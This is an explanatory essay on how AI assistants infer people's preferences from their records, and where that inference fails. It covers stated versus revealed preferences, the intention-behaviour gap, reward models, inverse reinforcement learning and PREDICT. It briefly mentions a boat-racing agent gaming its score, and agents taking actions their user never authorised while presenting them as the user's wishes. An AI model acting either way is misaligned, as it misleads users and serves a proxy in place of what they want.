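# Inferring human preferences from past statements and actions, and where the inference fails

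## The problem and its terms

An AI system can infer a person's preferences from their past statements and actions instead of asking about every case. It analyses what the person has written, bought, rated or chosen, predicts what they would say, do or agree to in a new case, and treats that prediction as their preference. Recommender systems, which select films, songs and posts for users, work largely this way. So does much of chatbot training, where people compare replies and developers train the model to produce the kind of reply that people favour. AI personal assistants that book, buy and write for users rely on the same inference, sometimes before the user knows there is a choice to make.

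The idea has roots in economics, where rational choice theory holds that people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can. If they do, an observer can infer their preferences from their choices. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumption in much of machine learning. For example, many designers of recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. The assumption matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, because a capable system will pursue a wrong estimate of what people want as effectively as a right one. A system that accurately predicts a person's answers to familiar questions may still have no sound basis for predicting their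 answers to unfamiliar ones.

### Observe, infer, act

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the method in three steps. First, the system observes what its user says and does. Second, it infers the user's preferences. Third, it tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps while working with the user and asking questions when something is unclear. The scheme does not specify the form of an inferred preference, which could be a sentence, a ranking or a mathematical function.

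*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that carries out all three steps with sentences. A language model turns screenshots and other traces of computer use into short claims about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the claim that the user has an invitation gets 1.0 because the invitation is visible, but the claim that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because nobody has said so. Each claim also has a decay factor, which is lower the sooner the claim is likely to become outdated. "Is a Ph.D. student" gets 1.0, while "is debugging a memory leak" (a software fault that a programmer hopes to fix within days) gets 0.6. After one such invitation, an assistant that acts on these claims found Shaikh a place to rent a suit within budget.

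Coco, a newer desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), uses the results of the third step as input to the first. It watches the screen, writes down a guess at the user's immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. It counts an accepted offer as evidence that the moment was right and a dismissed offer as evidence that it was wrong. It also looks for moments when it offered nothing and the user then got stuck or kept repeating the same operation, and it scores those as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues concede that such moments suggest possible occasions for help but do not confirm that the user wanted any.

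The scheme is appealing partly because nobody has to write their values down. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the observation that designers often cannot specify by hand what a machine should aim at, even for a single task. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a well-known case in which an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A record of how people behave might replace the specification that the designers failed to write. But Gabriel warns that someone must still choose whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and that those people can be mistaken.

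The data already exist in people's messages, calendars, receipts and searches. Researchers have also steadily widened what they count as evidence of preferences. Jeon and colleagues list demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two options, and even a person pushing a robot away or switching it off.

Christiano thought the approach's most important advantage was that work on it can begin at once. Researchers can build systems that watch a user, guess what the user wants and help with it, in applications that people already care about, and can deal with difficulties as they arise. If AI can act effectively in a domain but cannot yet serve inferred goals there, that is a fairly clear sign that control is lagging behind capability. He called the approach particularly promising, though he doubted its assumption that one can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing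 it.

### The terms

Suppose Mara has an assistant that stores two years of her messages and purchases. Her *record* is the stored statements and actions from which a system learns. A *statement* is anything she has said or written that bears on what she wants, including survey answers and ratings, such as a text telling her sister that she means to cook more. An *action* is a choice that had consequences, such as paying for a delivered curry later that evening. Her remark that she hardly ever orders in is about her actions, but it counts as a statement whether or not it is true. "Mara likes curry" is an inference from the record, not part of it. Shaikh and colleagues make the same distinction in their program between observations, which are facts about what appeared on the screen, and the claims the model draws from them, which are assumptions that may be false.

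A *preference* is a person's ranking of options. On a weekday evening, Mara ranks the Thai place round the corner above the pizzeria, and the pizzeria above anything across town. Researchers disagree about whether such a ranking exists before anyone asks about it. The revealed-preference tradition takes the ranking as given and treats choices as evidence of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes a similar view of unfamiliar situations, in which preferences form as people reflect and are seldom "waiting to be extracted". The dispute matters little for the Thai place and the pizzeria, since Mara has chosen between them dozens of times. It matters a lot when she has never made a similar choice, because the system may be looking for a preference she has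 not yet formed.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. If R is Mara's reward function, then R(a) > R(b) whenever she prefers a to b. Suppose R gives the Thai place 8, the pizzeria 5 and a restaurant across town 1. Unlike a ranking, these numbers also express how much she prefers one option to another. Suppose also that the Thai place has a table only half the time, and on the other evenings she ends up across town. Trying it then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 for going straight to the pizzeria. The ranking alone is not enough to work this out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that human preferences generally do.

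A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Part of Mara's policy is to move a meeting if it clashes with a doctor's appointment, but to move lunch if a meeting clashes with lunch. Christiano pictures a person's complete policy as a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Nobody has such a table, and Mara's record supplies only a few entries of hers, for situations she happened to face over two years.

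There are two broad ways to supply the missing rows. *Imitation* means training a system to reproduce what the person would say or do, with no separate model of what the person wants. *Preference inference* means estimating a hidden ranking or reward function that explains the record, and then choosing whatever scores well on it. The computer scientist Daniel Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, attaches a question to each: "What would the human do?" for imitation and "Why?" for preference inference. When Mara's Tuesday call clashes with something, an imitating assistant suggests Thursday at ten, because that is what she usually suggests. An assistant that has inferred that she guards her mornings for writing might suggest Wednesday at four, a time she has never once proposed. If the inference is right, she gets a better slot than she would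 have thought of herself. If she was only ever avoiding one talkative colleague, she gets a worse one. (Usage varies between writers. Gabriel applies the word "imitation" to methods that do estimate an expert's reward function, which Brown would file under inference.)

### What a person will say, agree to and endorse

A system that predicts a person's responses may be predicting what she would say, what she would do, or what she would choose after reflection, and these are easily confused. Suppose a gym offers Mara a discounted twelve-month contract. If a friend asks whether she is tempted, she will say she would love to join, as she has said about every such offer for two years. If an assistant shows her the contract with a button to accept it, she will accept, because the discount ends tonight. If she first read the cancellation clause and thought about how rarely she used her last membership,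 she would turn it down. Even if the assistant could predict all three responses correctly, its designers would still have to decide which to treat as her preference.

A prediction of what Mara will say to her friend is a forecast of her words. *Predicted agreement* is the system's estimate of the chance that she would assent to a given statement or proposal, perhaps 0.9 for the contract. Assent needs a definite proposal, so the estimate depends on how and when someone puts the proposal to her, and the deadline is part of the reason the estimate for the contract is so high. *Endorsement* is agreement that she would keep after understanding the matter and reflecting on it. Anyone can check a forecast of her words or her assent by asking her and comparing her answer with the forecast. Endorsement is much harder to check because she may well answer before she understands the matter.

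Gabriel gives a longer list of things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what a person would want if rational and informed), interests and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites the list and says that the AI literature often confuses its items. The confusion is understandable, because behaviour is what systems can observe, and it is a fair guide for many purposes. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Mara's click is good evidence of what she will click next, but much weaker evidence of whether she is glad of either click.

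Writers who aim at endorsement have to define reflection, and they disagree about how. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* proposes an agent that scores each action by how good its human operator would consider it upon reflection, then picks the action with the highest score. The same page notes that a formal version needs a definition of "upon reflection". The definition matters because Mara might reach one verdict after an hour alone with the contract and another after an hour with a friend who loves the gym.

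*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead ties reflection to a date. It evaluates the whole course of events, τ, by the preferences the person holds at the end, θ_T. The quantity D(τ; θ_T) is the person's dissatisfaction looking back. It is high if the person would at that point prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if the person stably supports what happened. This measure can give a different result from the Arbital formula. Mara might sign in January, get used to the monthly payment and have no complaint by December, without ever having examined the contract. Her dissatisfaction would be low, even though she would have refused in January if she had reflected.

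### A meeting, a restaurant and a city plan

Mara gives her assistant three jobs. The first is to move her weekly meeting. The record contains about forty earlier moves with the same colleagues. This case is *routine*, meaning that it closely resembles many in the record, few considerations bear on it, and Mara can see at a glance whether the result suits her. What she would say about the new time, what she would agree to and what she would endorse are nearly always the same, so treating a prediction of one as a prediction of the others does little harm.

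Mara also wants the assistant to book restaurants for the coming month. The record is full of late dinners at loud places in the centre, but she has since had a baby and now wants an early table within walking distance of home. This is a case of *preference drift*, a change in a person's preferences after the record was made. The problem is the age of the evidence, since the bookings are no harder than before and she can judge them perfectly well. Decay factors like those of Shaikh and colleagues would help somewhat by giving less weight to old claims about where she likes to eat, but they would not supply her current preferences.

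Finally, the city council is consulting residents on a plan that would close several streets to cars, allow taller buildings near the station and pay for a tram with a new levy. Mara has never considered the plan, and she asks the assistant to answer for her. A case is *complex* when the person's record contains nothing like it, when it involves many considerations and the weight of each depends on the others, or when it has consequences that the person cannot assess. The city plan is complex in all three ways.

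Christiano drew a similar contrast when he wrote that the three-step scheme can work for driving from one point to another but probably not for designing a city. The assistant knows that Mara has complained about traffic and her rent, bought a bicycle last spring, and worries about a friend whose shop depends on deliveries by van. Some of these facts suggest that she would favor the plan, and others that she would oppose it. How much her rent should count depends on whether taller buildings would lower it, which Mara does not know. The assistant might still correctly predict that she would answer "sounds good" if someone surveyed her in the street, but that prediction would not show what she would endorse if she understood the plan.

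*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between situations in which a user's stated preferences determine an action and situations in which they do not. An agent that misses this distinction may take actions its user never authorised and present them as the user's wishes. A situation can be indeterminate in this sense without being complex. If two times for the weekly meeting are equally convenient, Mara's preferences don't determine which to choose, and the assistant may as well toss a coin. But if it tossed a coin to decide what to say about the city plan, the result would be presented to the council as Mara's opinion.

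## What statements and actions each show

An assistant that plans Mara's meals would buy different groceries depending on whether it trusted her texts to her sister about cooking more or her payments for delivered curry. Economists call the preference she expresses in the texts a *stated preference* and the one inferred from her payments a *revealed preference*. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out that nobody can observe either kind directly. However, only the revealed kind refers to an actual choice.

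The usual argument for trusting actions is that they require people to give something up. Anyone can tell a pollster that they support local shops, but shopping there takes time and money, and few people will spend either to keep up a pretence. This does make insincerity less likely, but an action can still fail to match a preference for other reasons, such as habit or a mistaken belief.

### Five places to look

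Evidence of what a person wants might come from their statements, private thoughts, actions, emotional reactions and brain activity. Psychology gives little support to the idea that these all measure one hidden quantity and would agree if each were accurate enough. Preferences vary with the context, the framing and the number of options, which may mean that people construct them when they choose.

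The five also partly depend on one another. A system has access to private thoughts only when the person reports them, and those reports are statements. The person's own view of those thoughts is limited too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for their reasons they tend to offer whatever explanation seems plausible. Emotional reactions need interpreting. A camera can record Mara frowning at a restaurant suggestion, but people also frown when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes. Researchers learn what a pattern of brain activity means by matching it against what people said or chose, so any errors in those measures carry over to the interpretation of brain recordings.

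In practice, then, a record consists mostly of statements and actions, with emotional reactions as an occasional hint about how to read them.

### What statements add

Statements can cover cases that have never occurred. Watching Mara cannot show whether she would ride a tram that the city has not built. Medical researchers have the same problem with tests and treatments that patients cannot choose because regulators have not approved them or insurers do not cover them. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* describes the usual solution, the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few features. Such experiments can predict real choices well, at least in healthcare.

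Statements can also give reasons. Suppose Mara turns down three dinner invitations from the same couple. She may dislike them, or she may have no babysitter. The assistant could not work out which from a fourth refusal, but it might from one sentence from her. The two explanations call for opposite responses to the next invitation.

But people adapt what they say to suit the listener and to match the person they would like to be. Mara's sister cooks every night, which may be why Mara talks to her about cooking. Even sincere statements of intent don't reliably predict what people will do, and psychologists have spent decades measuring the gap between the two.

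### From intending to doing

McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour across many kinds of behaviour. Squaring it gives 0.28, so differences in intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41, or about 17% of the variance. These percentages are low, but both correlations are above the older ceiling of about 0.3 that Lee Ross and Nisbett gave in *The Person and the Situation* for predicting someone's behaviour in a new situation from their traits or past behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours intentions, because participants in the intention studies report their intentions for the same behaviour that is later measured.

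Experiments show that changing people's intentions affects their behaviour less than the correlations might suggest. In 47 tests that McDermott cites, researchers raised people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. A later analysis of physical activity alone found changes of 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour.

A more intuitive measure is the share of people with an intention who did not act on it. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, put that share at 46% for physical activity, and a later update found 47.6%. In the update, a third of all participants did less than they had intended, while only 4.2% were active without having intended to be. A stated intention not to exercise is therefore much better evidence of what someone will do than a stated intention to exercise.

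The people who did not exercise may still have wanted to. *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, found that those who later reported exercising regularly had stronger intentions than those who did not, but also firmer plans and more automatic habits, which are not preferences. Some of the gap also comes from how researchers measure it. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, object that studies often ask about exercising "regularly" over six months and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. People's intentions also change considerably in the meantime. In one study they cite, about half the variation in intentions to be active was within individuals over time rather than between people. They suggest asking people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then checking whether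 they went. An assistant could do the same with Mara, and would learn more from her answer on Thursday than from her New Year's resolution.

### Being wrong about one's own reasons

Explanations are harder to check than intentions, because a person can later see whether they did what they intended but may never find out that their explanation was wrong. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the question of when people want an AI to draft an email for them.

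In one study, fifty office workers compared invented requests to a project manager. The sixteen requests covered every combination of urgent or not urgent, laborious or quick to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. In one, a director needs a slide for a call that starts in an hour. In another, the chief legal officer wants a long transition plan by the end of next month. Each participant saw fifteen pairs of requests and chose which request in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a response to, for 750 choices in all. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

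Lai and colleagues analysed the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each request i a strength s_i such that people choose i over j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Across the sixteen requests, strength correlated with effort at 0.597 and with urgency at about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice, but in 66% of their answers when they looked back at the end.

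Lai and colleagues then compared several rules for predicting the choices.

| Rule | Weight on urgency, effort, sender, type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the more common answer | none | 55.2% |
| What participants said mattered | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% each | 58.9% |
| Machine-learning model (random forest) | learned from the choices | 60.5% |
| What the choices showed | 0%, 55%, 22.5%, 22.5% | 61.3% |

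An assistant built on what users said mattered to them would have predicted their choices slightly less accurately than one that weighted everything equally. An assistant built on their choices would have done better, but only by 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of the 750 choices. Even this margin slightly overstates the behavioural rule's advantage, since its weights came from the same choices it had to predict. Lai and colleagues tested the random forest more fairly, on choices it had not learned from, and it still beat the stated weights by 2.8 points.

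The comparison is also slightly unfair to the participants, who gave effort an average rank of 2.18, almost the same as urgency. The rule meant to represent their views exaggerates this difference by giving urgency a third more weight than effort. Lai and colleagues still call the result a complete inversion of preferences.

No one in the study actually sent an email, so the choices had no consequences and were statements too. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of statement: people's verdicts on particular cases and their general accounts of what mattered to them. The verdicts predicted people's other verdicts better than the general accounts did. This suggests that a designer who cannot watch people act should at least show them cases instead of asking them for rules.

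Lai and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The first is that admitting to wanting help with hard work sounds less professional than wanting help with deadlines, which would mean people know their reasons and hide them. The second is that stressful deadlines are easier to remember, which would mean people don't know their reasons. Participants who were uneasy with AI described their own choices least accurately, which Lai and colleagues read as a sign of embarrassment. But even among those at ease with it, the correlation between stated and actual priorities was only 0.09.

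### What does not go into words

Some preferences may be hard to put into words, even for someone who is honest and has thought about them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's taste a written list of criteria leaves out. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. From these they built 42 tasks that involved predicting what people had done with the texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers upvoted a joke.

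Each task has three nested models. The narrowest, V (for "verifiable"), uses only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether software passes its tests. The next, VA, adds criteria expressed in words, such as whether a proof contains unjustified steps, which a language model uses to score each text. The widest, VAT, also takes the texts themselves as input and learns from examples which ones people favoured, without anyone having to explain why. The *articulability gap* is whatever VAT can predict that VA cannot.

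They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that words capture is

(AUC of VA − 0.5) / (AUC of VAT − 0.5).

For stories that Reddit users voted on, VA scored 0.665 and VAT 0.792. The share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, articulated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Single tasks varied more widely, and in some coding tasks the criteria missed as much as 28%. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of what could be predicted about Reddit votes on jokes. Across tasks, the share that criteria missed tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. They missed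 none of it for best-of lists of fiction, which editors or judges pick.

Longer lists of criteria narrowed the gap but did not close it. For the Reddit stories, Spangher and colleagues increased the number of criteria from 8 to 144, which raised VA's score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would not take it past 0.668. Better instructions and stronger language models as judges did not close the gap either. VAT's score is less secure, since it fell towards an estimated 0.73 as they removed cues unrelated to quality, which also narrowed the gap. When two people read texts that VAT rated highly and VA did not, they noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found it hard to say what they consisted of.

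The gap affects which text a system picks. When VA and VAT picked different papers as the most likely to attract citations, VAT was right 4.4 times as often as VA. For stories, the ratio was 1.5.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the missing part is *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot tell. They inferred the gap by ruling out other explanations, and several remain open. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might well have supplied some that the automated search missed. The outcomes are also imperfect evidence of preference, since researchers cite papers for many reasons besides liking them. The study concerns a community's shared taste, and its equations group one person's quirks with random noise, so it does not directly measure how much of Mara's taste in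 restaurants she could put into words. It does make it plausible that her bookings reflect something her own list of criteria would leave out.

### What gets mixed into actions

If choices can reveal preferences that people cannot express, that is a good reason to learn from them, but choices also reflect much else. Economists long assumed that preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and visible in choices. *Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts how behavioural research found that real choices systematically violate these assumptions. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) therefore distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. It names five conditions that make the two more likely to diverge: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties,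 and choices that trade the present against the future.

Mara's phone contract could meet all five. It renewed automatically last year, the rival tariffs are almost impossible to compare, and she has never tried another network. She signed up because of an advert, and she got the free handset at once but made payments for two years. An assistant that looked only at her payments would conclude that she liked the network.

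Passive choices are especially hard to interpret. In some countries people are organ donors unless they opt out, and in others only if they opt in, and many people stay with the default. *Nudging to donate organs* considers the possibility that they take the default as a recommendation from experts. If so, they may have no settled preference and follow the advice, or they may truly prefer whatever the policy-makers prefer. Under an opt-out rule, the register records both kinds of people the same way as a committed donor who would have signed up anyway.

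Constraints can make an action look like a preference. If Mara takes the bus because she cannot afford to park, her bus fares are no evidence that she prefers buses. False beliefs can instead hide a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who may be walking towards a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. If that person ends up eating elsewhere, the meal does not reveal their preference for noodles.

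Evans and colleagues also model temptation, using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Suppose a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they compare 100 with 55 and take the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare about 3.23 with 3.44 and choose the $110, but on the thirtieth day they will change their mind and take the $100. In one of their examples, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, these choices imply that the agent prefers doughnuts. Under their model, the probability that the agent prefers the café is 0.59, slightly better than even.

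According to a blog summary of their paper (Healthcare Economist, 2008), Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices that people make after long experience, and some weight to people's own reports of their preferences.

### The smoker and the donor

Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An assistant that trusted this person's actions over their statements would conclude that they want to smoke and keep them supplied with cigarettes. It would predict their purchases very well while working against their wish to quit. This is why Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still fail to identify what the person values.

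Looking at more of the man's actions can help show whether he wants to quit. He may have paid for nicotine patches, or he may walk home the long way to avoid the tobacconist, and people seldom go to such trouble over a wish they do not have. But the assistant still has to decide which of his actions express his preference and which are lapses, and the most natural way to decide is by what he says about them. His cigarette purchases alone don't show this, because a man who smokes just as much, enjoys it and has no intention of stopping would buy the same cigarettes.

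Statements can be misleading evidence of what a person wants. Suppose a man tells his friends every December that he is going to give to famine relief, and never does. If statements were always the truer evidence, an assistant with access to his bank account should send the money, but few people would want an assistant that did. People can say they will give without giving anything, and saying so makes a good impression. Such statements can mislead researchers as easily as friends. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticise an online study of nearly 8,000 people for using the phrase "motivate action" in its title to describe the effect of certain climate interventions, when it had measured only what people said they intended to do.

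His statements are evidence too. He may have been short of money each December, or may have forgotten, or given up when the charity's website rejected his card. These obstacles could keep him from acting on a sincere wish, much as addiction does for the smoker, but an assistant can easily remove them. It can wait until he has been paid, fill in the form for the amount he mentioned and ask him in private whether to send it. If he says yes, his friends were right to believe him. If he says no year after year, with money in the account and nobody watching, his announcements were probably about how he wants others to see him, or about a wish to be more generous, which may be real but does not authorise the assistant to make a payment.

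The same approach would not work on the smoker, because offering him a cigarette in private and counting his acceptance as his preference would only measure his addiction again. A formula that combines both kinds of evidence must include an explanation of why a person's words and actions disagree, and that explanation will differ between two people whose records show the same disagreement.

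## Imitating a person and inferring a preference

To make decisions from Mara's record, an assistant can copy her, using behavioural cloning or a language model that answers in her voice. It can instead estimate what she wants, using a reward model, inverse reinforcement learning or a written description of her preferences. Every method of estimating relies on an *error model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their preferences. The error model is easy to overlook because it is often a single number in a formula, but it can determine whether the assistant renews or cancels Mara's gym membership.

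### Copying her actions

*Behavioural cloning* turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem. The training data are pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the person took in it. For Mara's weekly meeting, s might include who is attending and which slots are free, and a is the slot she proposed. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π_θ to maximise

Σ log π_θ(a | s)

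over all the pairs, which makes her recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose she proposed Thursday at ten and the policy gave that slot a probability of 10%. The pair then contributes log 0.1, or −2.30, to the sum. Raising the probability to 70% improves the contribution to −0.36. The result is a policy that takes a new clash and returns a probability for each free slot.

This calculation doesn't represent what Mara wants from a meeting time. Brown lists cloning as computationally efficient but prone to compounding errors, because one odd choice can lead the copy into situations Mara never faced.

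Cloning also works only where the machine can do the same things as the person. In a post on the pitfalls of learning from human behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans note that software would never perform most of the actions in videos and books. Even when a person and a machine share a task, their versions of it may differ too much. For example, Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a self-driving car could easily use records of people driving in the 1930s.

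### Answering in her voice

Developers who use a language model don't have to define the situations and actions in advance. They can put part of Mara's record into the model's prompt, add a new question and instruct the model to answer as she would. This method, called *in-context learning*, doesn't change the model's parameters, so it optimises nothing for Mara. The model outputs either a reply in her style or a probability for each of several replies.

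Developers can instead *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on her messages so that each word she wrote becomes more probable given the words before it. This is behavioural cloning, with the preceding text as the situation and the next word as the action. It produces a new set of parameters for her alone. A language model that uses one person's record to answer as that person is a *digital twin*, however it was given the record.

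Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that fine-tuning on a person's own examples requires many examples, while in-context learning needs only a few. But neither method produces a description of the person's preferences that they could read and correct, so if Mara's twin keeps turning down invitations from a couple she likes, there is no written preference for her to delete.

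### Learning a score from comparisons

A *reward model* is a reward function learned from examples, usually in the form of a neural network. The training data are pairs of options together with the person's verdict on which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which Lai and colleagues used to analyse choices between emails, gives each option a positive strength. In a reward model, that strength is exp(r), where r is the option's reward, so the probability that the person prefers A to B is

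P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one is higher by one point, that option has a 73% chance, and a three-point difference raises this to 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The formula already includes a simple error model, in which people sometimes pick the worse option, more often when the rewards are close.

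A reward model gives a score to any option, including options that nobody has compared. It doesn't act, so developers then train a policy to earn high scores. In chatbot training, the policy is the language model that writes the replies.

The second step can produce behaviour better than any in the training data. Brown's example is T-REX, a method he and colleagues published in 2019. They trained a reward model on twelve recordings of an Atari driving game, ranked from worst to best. The best recording scored 84 points, and a program that maximised the learned reward scored 520. A perfect copy of the best player would have scored about 84. The program could do better because the ranking contained information about what made one drive better than another, and the reward model could extrapolate from it.

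A later method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. It clones the player, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the noisier versions as worse. This assumption is reasonable when the player is much better than chance. It would fail badly on the smoker who wants to quit, because someone who acted at random would probably smoke less than he does. D-REX would rank the random behaviour lower and could infer that smoking is one of his goals.

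A comparison also gives no information about features that the options share. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths for a robot, one of which crosses a rug. The choice shows how the person feels about the rug, but since both paths reach the goal, it does not show whether the person cares about reaching it. If Mara compares two restaurants on her street, the assistant learns nothing about how far she would travel for dinner.

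### Working backwards from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a reward function and finds behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inputs are the recorded situations and actions, the other actions available, and a model of what each action leads to. The Bayesian version also needs a prior P(R), which is the plausibility of each reward function R before considering the record.

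To connect rewards with actions, researchers usually assume that people choose noisily, with a preference for better actions:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_R(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ that the person could have taken. Q_R(s, a) is the value of an action, meaning the total reward the person can expect after taking it and acting as well as possible from then on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With only two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

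Mara's weekday dinners had rewards of 8 for the Thai place, 5 for the pizzeria and 1 for a restaurant across town. If β is 0.5 and all three have a table, she goes to the Thai place 80% of the time, the pizzeria 18% and the one across town 2%. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 2, she goes to the Thai place more than 99% of the time.

Bayes' rule then runs the formula in reverse:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R).

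The product runs over all the recorded actions, so a reward function gains probability if it makes those actions likely. There are usually too many candidates to score them all, so a common shortcut, described by Brown, is to start from one reward function and repeatedly propose a small change. The program accepts the change if it makes the function more probable given the record. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a chance proportional to the ratio of the new probability to the old. The functions it passes through form a sample of the plausible ones. With this sample, an assistant can find where the candidates disagree and ask the person about those cases, which it couldn't do with a single best guess.

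Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the exponential formula is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. But the formula also implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so it cannot describe someone who makes the same serious mistake every day. A system that applies it to the smoker must infer either that he values smoking or that he acts almost at random.

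*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that makes this weakness precise. Even with unlimited data, the noisy-choice assumption leads to the right behaviour only for people who take the best action more often than any other. It is unclear whether Mara goes to the gym often enough to meet that condition.

### Writing the preference in words

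A system can also state an inferred preference as a sentence, as Shaikh and colleagues' program does using screenshots. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to test such sentences against behaviour.

PREDICT starts from a task that the user has already done, such as summarising an article. A language model does the same task using the preferences it has inferred so far. If its result differs from the user's, the model revises the inferred preferences to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times. It then splits the preferences into components. For example, "write a tweet with emojis and alliterations" becomes separate entries for emojis and alliterations. It scores each component against the user's other examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), and deletes any whose average score is below 0.25. The output is a short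 list that a person can read and edit, and that another program can follow.

The first test was a simple grid world in which simulated users collected objects of the colours and shapes they liked. PREDICT earned an average reward of 1.40, compared with 2.06 for a program given the true preferences. Behavioural cloning earned −0.01, hardly better than the −0.07 of a program given no information about the user. The cloning program had trained on a thousand recordings of other users but at most five of the user it was meant to copy.

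In the second test, the programs wrote summaries and emails. A language model scored how well each text fitted the user's true preferences, again from −2 to +2.

| Information the program used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| PREDICT's description | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's past examples in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Description and past examples | 1.32 | 1.64 |
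| The true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

Imitation from examples did as well as the written description on emails and better on summaries. It worked best when the user wanted a distinctive format, such as a screenplay. PREDICT was better at tone. When a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to write several near misses, such as using hashtags for emphasis and adding playful emojis. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so each captured something the other missed.

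All the users in these tests were simulated. In the writing test, each was a language model with a short list of preferences in its instructions, so the test shows that PREDICT can partly recover a written list from texts that a model produced by following it. The gap that Spangher and colleagues measured between taste and written criteria suggests that real people's preferences may not come in that form.

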